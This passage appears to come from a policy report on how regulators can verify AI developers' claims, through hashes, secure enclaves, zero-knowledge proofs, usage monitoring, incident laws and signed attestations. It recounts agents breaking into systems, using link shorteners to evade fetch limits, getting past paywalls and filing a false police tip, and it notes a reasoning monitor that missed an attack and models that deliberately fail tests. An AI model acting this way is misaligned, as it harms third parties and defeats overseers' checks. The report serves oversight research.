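ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its algorithm only when a change increases its typical order size by more than 5 per cent. Ten recalibrations of 4 per cent each would increase order size by 48 per cent without triggering a test. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested instead of the previous one. The second recalibration would then bring the total increase to about 8 per cent and trigger a test. An AI developer that adjusts its system prompt every week could do the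 same by running a short set of standard tasks after each edit and comparing the results with those from the last full test.

### Fingerprints of models and settings

A regulator can detect unreported changes with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash is 64 characters long whether the file contains a one-line prompt or 140 gigabytes of weights. If someone alters a single weight, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

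At Knight, hashing the router's files on each server would have taken minutes and shown that the eighth did not match.

For an AI product, the developer should hash the system prompt, tools, filters and computing budget as well as the weights. A hash of the weights alone might not distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in their safeguards. If the developer hashes each component separately, a regulator can see which one has changed without reading any of them. If a setting has only a few possible values, an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the setting before hashing it.

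A hash shows that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. If a developer stores the weights less precisely to save memory, the hash changes regardless of whether the model becomes much worse or behaves almost exactly as before.

Developers have financial reasons to replace the system that was checked with a different one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several substitutions that customers could not detect from the text they receive, including running a smaller model at busy times, using less precise weights, changing the hidden prompt, reducing the amount of reasoning, and returning a stored answer to a similar question.

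A dishonest developer could also defeat a simple hash check by storing the approved file on the server, hashing it on request and running something else. The regulator needs evidence that the server is actually running the hashed file. Protected hardware or a mathematical proof can provide that evidence.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that uses secure enclaves to link a test result to the model that users later receive. The auditor first agrees the test with the regulator. The procedure then has six steps:

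1. An enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, so that the developer and the auditor can check that nobody has altered it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave hashes the model, the test program and the test questions, and runs the test.
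4. It signs the score together with those hashes and publishes the record in a public log.
5. When the developer offers the model to users, another enclave loads it, hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log.
6. Each user receives, with every answer, a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

Engineers call these signed records "attestations", but a chip signs them and no person is answerable for what they contain.

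Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It ran on ordinary processors because that type of enclave could not use the graphics chips on which AI models normally run. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics chip accounted for the rest of the difference. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would have taken four and a half minutes, compared with two and a half seconds on the graphics chip. The researchers expect that enclaves with graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

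Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits each so that it would fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. They suggest that a developer could audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, because an enclave can certify that the copy was made from the full model. That would be risky when the developer claims that a system cannot do something. The weaker copy might fail at a task the full model can do, so a regulator should insist on testing the version that users get.

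Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the same test on several makers' hardware and compare the results, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. Both reports are about governments checking each other. A national regulator checking a company usually faces a less powerful opponent, though the company may have the machines in its own building.

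Even secure hardware can't stop a developer from running a second, unaudited model on ordinary servers. The developer could then send the regulator's questions to the audited model and everyone else's to the unaudited one. The regulator should therefore collect signed records from ordinary users, who would not receive valid records from the unaudited model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data that went into it. The developer of an AI model first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash does. With each answer, the developer can then supply a proof that lets anyone check that the committed model gave that answer. The checker does not need to have the weights or trust a chip maker.

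Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

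*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Some proof systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number of about two billion, which makes the chance of missing an error at most one in two billion. Real proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to the whole computation, and use random numbers to hide the secret ones.

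These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. According to *DiFR* (2025), a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, and estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) put FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, close to Song's figure. The table's entries for both systems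 come from Solberg, except FlashProve's proving time, which is Song's estimate.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | About 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Longest text in one proof | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens | 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the input |
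| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 megabytes | About 19 megabytes |
| What a proof covers | The whole answer | One token, unless the user chooses a looser check of every token |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

At these costs, developers are unlikely to prove every answer, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Sable's proofs cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 1,000 answers a day would cost about $64. If the developer used a different model for 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of them. The regulator should choose the sample after users have received their answers, and get the answers from the users. Otherwise the developer could run the approved model afterwards and prove an answer that nobody received.

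However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, because Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, which would take less than three weeks at 1,000 proofs a day. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A regulator checking a closed model would need something like FlashProve, whose default proofs cover only one token.

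A harder problem is that neither system proves the model in its original form. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. To make results exactly repeatable, both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model differed from the original in its most likely next token at 13.7 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version differed at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 per cent on another. The developer has to test and serve the converted model, because the proof does not cover the original.

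Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to check the model as it normally runs. The developer commits to the weights, hidden prompts, tool templates and rules for choosing each token, and then proves a random sample of the computation. But under the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as many samples. Song has so far demonstrated the system mainly on small models, and proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

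Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the intermediate values of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals some of them for checking. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a computation by a seven-billion-parameter model. The faster method relies on an assumption about how different models' internal values differ, and its proofs disclose some of the weights.

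A regulator may not need any of these proofs if it can get the model. With the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token, it can run the request again and compare the answers. Song notes that customers of a closed model never have all three, but a regulator with the kind of access Article 92 of the AI Act provides might have them. Rerunning an answer takes about as much computation as producing it did.

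### A proven score on a poor test

An enclave or a proof can establish that a particular model scored 12 out of 200 on a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. A model that deliberately failed would still receive a valid certificate of its low score. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that, for rules in general, someone still has to work out whether a limit addresses the danger, even after a verifier confirms that a model scored below it. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is so undeveloped that many important properties may be impossible to verify, even with secure hardware.

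A developer could also test twenty slightly different versions and release the one that scored lowest for a dangerous ability. Every signature would be genuine, even though the low score might be due to luck. To prevent this, the public log should include every test run, and the regulator should retest the chosen version with new questions.

### The same weights with a new tool

Suppose a developer claims that its assistant cannot find a private person's home address. In March, an assessor asks the assistant for the addresses of 300 volunteers. It gets none right, so its success rate for people like them is probably below 1 per cent. A secure enclave signs the result together with a hash of the model's weights.

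In May the developer gives the assistant a search tool that can read property records. The weights have not changed, so the hash still matches, but the assistant now finds 210 of the 300 addresses. The limit claim is now false, although the March result was genuine. If the enclave had signed a hash of the whole configuration, the regulator would have seen that the list of tools had changed and could have asked for a new test.

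But suppose the assistant already had the search tool in March, and the outside company that runs the tool added property records in May. The developer's configuration contains only the tool's name and web address, so even a hash of the whole configuration stays the same. As with Knight's old code, unchanged software has received untested inputs. The developer could restrict the tool to a fixed copy of its data and hash that copy along with everything else. If the assistant needs live data, the assessor will have to repeat the 300 questions at regular intervals.

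## Monitoring after release

Repeating a test shows assessors only how the system handles their own questions. After release, a regulator can also compare the developer's claim with what happens in ordinary use. For this comparison to test the claim, the regulator and the developer should agree beforehand on what would be evidence against it.

### Turning a claim into something a record can contradict

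Suppose a developer claims that its shopping agent never submits a form on a website without the user's approval. Before release, the developer and the regulator agree that a single submission without prior approval would contradict the claim. The developer then has to log approvals as well as submissions, because a log of submissions alone wouldn't show which ones the user had approved. Someone outside the product team checks the log every week for unapproved submissions. If one turns up, the regulator reviews its approval of the agent and decides whether to accept a fix, ask for a narrower claim or order the developer to withdraw the product.

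If they had not agreed on the observation in advance, the developer could blame each case on a confused user or an unusual website.

One example does not refute a claim about a rate. If the developer claims that no more than 1 submission in 10,000 lacks approval, a random sample of 50,000 should contain about five unapproved submissions at most. An agent exactly at the claimed limit would produce ten or more in such a sample about 3 per cent of the time, so ten would be a reasonable trigger for reopening the regulator's approval of the product. The regulator also needs to know how much people use the product, since 20 complaints a month is a much higher rate among 1,000 users than among 10 million.

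### Order records in trading

Trading supervisors can look for such contradictions in detailed records. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018 and which Britain kept after Brexit, require exchanges to record one code for the person or algorithm that decided to trade and another for the person or algorithm that carried out the order. The trading firm assigns each algorithm its code and may not reuse that code for another algorithm.

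A supervisor can use these codes to check a firm's inventory of algorithms. If the inventory describes algorithm A17 as trading only shares in large German companies, the supervisor can pull every order marked A17 and look for other shares. An order for shares in a small Italian company would mean that either the description or the code was wrong. But the firm chooses the codes, so if it kept using A17 after rewriting the program, the supervisor could not tell from the records that the program had changed.

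In the United States, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. The country then built its main trading record, the *Consolidated Audit Trail*, which collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options from all US exchanges and brokers. Firms generally report by the next morning, and the system links the reports so that investigators can follow an order from the broker to the exchange. It identifies the broker and the customer's account, but has no equivalent of the European code for each algorithm.

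Even this audit trail might not have exposed Citadel Securities' FastFill, which exploited a delay of four or five milliseconds between price feeds. The trail's rules allow a broker's clock to be off by up to 50 milliseconds. Unless the firm's clock was more accurate than that, investigators could not have told which price was available at the moment of a trade.

Exchanges also run surveillance programs that search for patterns of abuse. In *spoofing*, for example, a trader who wants to sell 500 shares places orders to buy 20,000, intending to cancel them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the 500 shares at the higher price and cancels the orders to buy. A surveillance program can flag accounts that repeatedly trade on one side of the market and cancel large orders on the other within seconds.

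A single exchange may miss a trader who places false orders there and sells the shares elsewhere. In the US, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, therefore searches for such patterns across exchanges. An alert gives investigators a reason to ask the firm how its algorithm decides to cancel orders, and trades to check the answer against. It does not prove intent, because a legitimate program may also cancel orders when prices move.

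### Five years of wrong labels

Some of the data in these records come from the supervised firms and can contain unintentional errors. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023) describes a coding error at Citadel Securities that is estimated to have mislabelled millions of orders between September 2015 and September 2020. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

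The labels concerned *short sales*, in which traders sell shares they do not own, usually borrowed ones. US brokers must mark each sell order as "long" if the seller owns the shares or "short" if not, with a third label for certain exempt short sales. Regulators routinely use these marks to police illegal short selling, as the SEC (2023) noted when announcing the case.

The error came from an arrangement meant to reduce message traffic. When filling a client's large order, the firm often bought shares in the market a few at a time and immediately sold each batch to the client at the same price. Some clients wanted one report at the end instead of one for each batch. When the firm's programmers delayed the reports, they also delayed the data going to the system that calculated how many shares the firm itself owned.

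Suppose the firm owns 100 shares, buys 500 in the market and immediately sells them to the client. It still owns 100, but the system has recorded only the purchase, so it shows 600. If another of the firm's programs now offers 300 shares for sale, the system marks the order long, although the firm would have to sell 200 shares it does not own. The delays in recording sales lasted minutes and sometimes several hours.

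The firm was supposed to review its order-marking system every year, including the programming logic, and it ran two automated checks every day. Neither the reviews nor the checks caught the error. Employees found it during an internal compliance review, and the firm fixed it three business days later. Before the error was found, the firm had sent the wrong marks to the SEC and other regulators in response to requests for data.

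The wrong marks did not benefit the firm. They affected both long and short sales, and only a small fraction of the orders the firm placed on its own account. A regulator searching for suspicious profits would have had no reason to examine the marks.

However, the firm had reported both halves of each client trade to FINRA immediately. An inspector could have taken the firm's morning position in a stock, added its reported purchases, subtracted its reported sales, and compared the result with the marks. The firm's daily tools also compared the marks with a separately calculated position, and the SEC does not explain why they failed. If they used the same delayed data, they would have repeated the mistake, which is a good reason for an inspector to use records that did not pass through the system under examination.

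Regulators can check an AI developer's logs by planting known events. For example, a regulator could open ordinary accounts, send 50 requests that the developer says it always flags, and later ask for all the requests flagged that month. If only 46 of the 50 appear, the developer is missing about 8 per cent of even these easy cases.

### What AI regulators can collect

Usage logs are AI's closest equivalent to order records. They can contain the user's request, the model's answer, the tools the model used and any warning from a filter. Developers search them with automated monitors, some of which also intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts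 a person.

Developers also publish selected findings about their customers' behaviour. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and tried to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Such cases can disprove a claim that nobody uses a model for cybercrime, but they cannot show how often people do, because the company reports only misuse that it detected and chose to describe.

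Incident reports, complaints and whistleblowers can provide evidence that is missing from the logs. An employee may know that a monitor has been off for a month, and a website owner who has never used the model may complain that an agent damaged their site. But victims can report only the damage they notice. Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. CyberScoop reported that two of the three had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, while Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had.

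No AI regulator has a system like the Consolidated Audit Trail for linking different developers' logs. If a criminal asks one company's model to find a weakness, a second to write the attack and a third to draft a misleading email, each company may see only a fairly ordinary request. According to Uuk, when the European Commission wanted to know how many safety incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had recently had, it had to ask the companies.

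A central record of every conversation would be hard to justify, since people reveal far more about themselves to chatbots than in an order to buy shares. A narrower record might be practical for agents, covering only their actions on other people's systems, such as payments, submitted forms and uploaded code. Each entry could include an identifier for the agent and its developer, so that a website owner who found a strange submission could trace it. Malicious users could remove the identifier, but it would help with accidents, where nobody is trying to hide.

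### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California and New York have made some incident reports compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the basic reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
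| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the developer must report | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents", with a definition close to California's |

California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
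- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds apply only after someone has been harmed. The theft of a model's weights would not count if nobody had yet been hurt, although a warning would be most useful then.

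New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of a reportable incident in 2025. It included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of a developer's controls and a model acting without a user's request, as long as the event provided evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The broader version would have produced more reports, many of them about minor failures, but these are the main way regulators learn about rare disasters.

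The deadlines are also counted from when the developer learns of the incident. New York's is 12 days shorter, but if a developer takes three months to notice an incident, the state still hears about it roughly three months late.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

News of an incident in the summer of 2026 took nearly that long to reach the organisation it affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the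 description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

Philadelphia police first learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The model had sent it 81 days earlier. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. According to The Business Times, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

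Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes four types of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it informed the White House and each agency involved.

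Anthropic found these cases in a review that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). It had not caught them as they happened. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

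The false tip should have been easy to detect, because Anthropic was using its own model internally and had no customer's privacy to protect. With a released product, a wrong submission is harder to recognise, because customers may hold some of the logs and many customers have legitimate reasons to submit forms.

Anthropic's earlier searches had similar delays. It did not find the January break-in until August, and the search that uncovered the other three came after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). So if a developer says it has found no incidents, a regulator should ask when it last searched and how long it took to find the previous incident. These accounts don't suggest that Anthropic was hiding anything, and outsiders know about the cases largely because it published them.

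Under California's definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the false tip or the break-ins, because they caused no injuries or catastrophe and the company found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. A regulator that relied on compulsory reports would therefore probably not have learned of them.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three break-ins it disclosed in July. It found that its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which checks the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed. Monitors should therefore also check evidence that the agent did not write, such as the network addresses it contacted.

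### Where monitoring fails

Even an honest and competent monitor may miss rare events. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in 1 conversation in 10 million and handles 100 million conversations a month. About ten of these conversations will be dangerous. A reviewer who examines a random 1 per cent of the conversations has a less than 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten.

Searching every transcript requires automation. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in its widest search for break-ins. At one minute per transcript, a person working eight hours a day and 230 days a year would have needed about 83 years. A regulator could check such a search by hiding known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

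Privacy also limits what anyone can search. Conversations may contain medical questions or a company's unreleased plans, and some business customers insist that the developer delete them immediately. A regulator rarely needs to read every conversation, so it can ask the developer to run an agreed search under an inspector's supervision and hand over only the totals and a small sample with names removed. If the developer keeps no conversations for some customers, it should say what share of use those customers account for, because claims based on the logs don't cover that use.

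If people run a published model on their own machines, the developer has no logs. Investigators may still find traces on a victim's network or a suspect's computer, but they will rarely learn how often the model refused or failed. The regulator can't undo the release, because people will keep their copies. Testing before publication therefore has to be much more demanding than for a model the developer can withdraw.

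Monitoring may also detect harm too late to prevent it. During one of the July break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, according to Fortune. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then obtained and used. Even a thorough weekly review would have found this several days later.

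When harm would be fast or irreversible, the monitor has to block the action, or the regulator has to watch for an earlier warning sign. If a developer claims that its filters stop people from getting help with biological weapons, the regulator should not wait for an attack to disprove it. The regulator and developer could agree to reopen the approval if anyone gets a detailed answer to a prohibited question, or if attempts to get round the filters suddenly succeed more often.

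### Findings that expire

An approval can also become unreliable before any monitor finds a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which findings lapse when their assumptions fail. The certificate would list conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and specify which changes require a new assessment. When such a change occurs, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed it.

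A finding about the shopping agent might have these conditions:

| Condition | How the regulator learns that it has failed | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| The model, system prompt and approval screen stay the same | A hash no longer matches | The finding is suspended until the agent passes a short retest |
| Customers use the agent only on shopping websites | The weekly log includes other kinds of site | The finding no longer covers those sites |
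| Each random sample of 50,000 submissions contains fewer than ten without approval | An inspector counts ten or more | The regulator reopens the approval |
| The last full assessment is less than a year old | The date passes | The finding lapses |

The second condition matters because a system can move into new uses without a software change. An agent that asks for approval properly on shopping websites might not do so on a police website, where the forms look different and mistakes are more serious.

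Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a developer's work as often as it tends to change. Auditors might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change daily. Other industries already use parts of this approach. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

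AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do. If every edit to a system prompt suspended a certificate, the certificate would rarely be valid and customers would learn to ignore it. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes but note that there is no consensus on how large a change in ability should trigger a new assessment.

A regulator can still set a provisional threshold. It could give the shopping agent 2,000 standard tasks after each change and require a full assessment if the share of forms submitted without approval rose significantly above the last assessed level. The regulator and the developer should also agree in advance on what happens to customers while a finding is suspended. If a shop depends on the agent to process orders, the developer might have to send every form to a person for approval until the retest is done.

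## Signed attestations, independent checkers and penalties for false statements

A developer usually learns before the regulator does that a safeguard has failed or that a finding no longer applies. To encourage prompt and accurate reports, the regulator can require a named person at the company to sign for its claims, and can punish false ones. A signed attestation is still only the developer's word, so the regulator also needs an independent checker who might discover that a claim is false.

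### What a signature adds

Many people usually contribute to a company's description of its system. Programmers explain it to product managers, who brief the sales staff, who write the presentation, and each can honestly blame someone else for an error. In its seven orders on misdescribed trading systems, the SEC fined only two individuals, both executives of Pipeline. Requiring someone to sign the description establishes in advance who is answerable for it.

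Signing also creates a duty to inquire. A chief executive who has to attest in writing that the filters work must ask someone, and that person has a reason to check before answering. These questions can turn up errors that nobody was trying to hide. They work less well when someone lies. At ITG, for example, the executive in charge of the secret trading desk misled the compliance department.

A signed statement gives the authorities a specific false claim to punish. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of US listed companies have had to certify their financial reports. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely instead on fines on the company.

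### Knight's certificate and the FCA's two attestations

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker's chief executive certifies each year that the firm has reviewed its controls and that they comply with the rule.

Knight Capital's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the firm's router lost more than $460 million. The SEC found the certificate defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. A firm can have a process for checking its software and still install the wrong version. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive, who had not noticed it, believed the certificate's wording met the rule's requirements.

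Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking how the router might malfunction. The chief executive could have relied on those reviews to sign a perfectly worded certificate and still been wrong, so better wording would not have prevented the loss.

Britain's FCA uses attestations differently. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, it obtained them where it wanted to be sure that a firm would fix a problem. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirms that two firms gave them. Such an attestation is mainly a promise about future work, so the regulator has to check later that the firm has done it. According to the reply, dated September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review, but it was early to expect any, and the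 FCA could check by other means. If one of the firms had promised to write a testing policy, for example, the FCA could simply ask for the policy and the last three tests that staff ran under it.

### A model attestation

Suppose a developer signs this statement: "Our model cannot meaningfully assist cyberattacks, and we test it rigorously before release." A regulator could do little with it, because the developer has not said which version of the model the statement covers and could defend almost any result by arguing over the definitions of "meaningfully" and "rigorously".

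The table shows how an invented developer might attest to the same ability in a form that a regulator could check.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| System version | Harrier 2.1, as identified by the attached hashes of its weights, system prompt, tools, filters and computing budget |
| Claim | With its filters off, the system did not take control of any of 300 practice company networks, in one attempt on each |
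| Test conditions | An outside contractor built the networks, which we did not use in training. A human expert had solved each one. The system had eight hours and 20 million tokens per network, and no internet access, but we loaded common hacking tools in advance |
| Elicitation effort | Four engineers spent six weeks improving the prompts and tools, and trained a copy of the model further on 2,000 solved exercises. Tripling the token budget raised the share of steps completed from 31 to 32 per cent |
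| Uncertainty | If these networks were typical, the success rate would probably be below 1 per cent (95 per cent upper bound). We do not know how typical they are |
| Known exceptions | In separate runs, the system took control of 12 networks after an expert gave it a password. We did not test industrial control systems |
| Expiry | Six months from signature, or sooner if a hash changes or we learn of a better result, which we will report within three working days |
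| Signer | The chief technology officer, who has read the full test report, questioned the head of testing and believes this statement to be accurate and complete |

The hashes let the regulator confirm that customers are using the system the developer tested. The claim is about past events that people could observe, so it is either true or false. Nobody could know that the system *cannot* take control of a network.

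An assessor who knows the test conditions can repeat the test. Suppose the assessor builds 30 new networks to the same specification and the system takes control of three. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, it would take control of three or more in only about one in 300 such sets of 30. The assessor should first check whether the new networks were easier, and then whether the developer described its own test accurately.

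The elicitation entry lets a reader judge whether more effort would have changed the result. In this case a larger budget made little difference, which is reassuring, though a cleverer method might still work. The uncertainty entry gives the statistical bound and the assumption behind it, because the bound means little if the networks were unusual.

The list of exceptions may be the most important part of the attestation in a dispute. Without it, the attestation could mislead the regulator about what happens when a criminal already has a password, even if every sentence were true. A developer that knows of a contrary result and leaves it off the list can't easily call the omission an oversight.

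An expiry date stops the developer from relying on a signed statement after the system or the state of knowledge has changed. The regulator wants a signer who is senior enough to delay a release and close enough to the tests to ask good questions. This may require two people. The head of testing could sign for the results, and the chief executive could sign that the testers got the time and access they asked for.

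Developers could take some of this from an existing standard. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, which sets out what information companies should share to show how rigorous their evaluations are. STREAM currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

A regulator should ask people to attest only to things they can find out. Nobody can honestly attest that a model has no hidden objective, so if a regulator required this, the people who signed would be those who had not understood what they were attesting to.

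### What counts as an honest mistake

Laws differ in which false statements they cover and which errors they excuse. The table also includes a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), because Congress may adopt a single national standard. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026.

| | Statements covered | Errors excused | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
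| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the AI Office's requests | Those that were neither intentional nor negligent | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, or about whether a large developer follows its own safety framework | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
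| New York, RAISE Act | False statements by large developers, in terms close to California's since the law's amendment | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Inaccurate statements or false impressions in the report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model | Any the developer did not know to be false, and reasonable statements made in good faith | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

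California's exception requires a statement to be both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a developer's filter stopped working in January, and in June an employee published a statement that it was working, believing this to be true. Whether the statement was reasonable depends on what the developer had done to check, and a company that had not tested the filter for five months would have a weak defence.

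The EU would also consider negligence, but under this provision only if the statement answered a request from the AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies to set up legal review and accuracy checks before a request arrives. Under the House bill, the developer would face no penalty for the statement because it did not know the filter was off. That is a poor rule for technical claims, since a company could avoid a penalty by not checking whether its claims are true.

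Reasonableness also protects developers who do careful work and turn out to be wrong, as a developer might have been after the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. Such a mistake would be harder to excuse if the developer's own engineers had suggested better tools and their managers had refused to try them. In either case, the excuse no longer applies if the developer learns the truth and leaves the statement in place for a year instead of correcting it within days, because it is then knowingly making a false statement.

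### Companies that overstated their use of AI

US authorities have punished false claims about AI under ordinary securities law. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, which settled without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia paid $225,000. It had told clients that it used machine learning on their spending and social media data to choose investments, but it used no such data. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

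Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had said the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances.

Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a more serious case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged that the founder raised more than $42 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand and the rate of automation was close to zero. The prosecutors' charges were criminal and carry a possible prison sentence.

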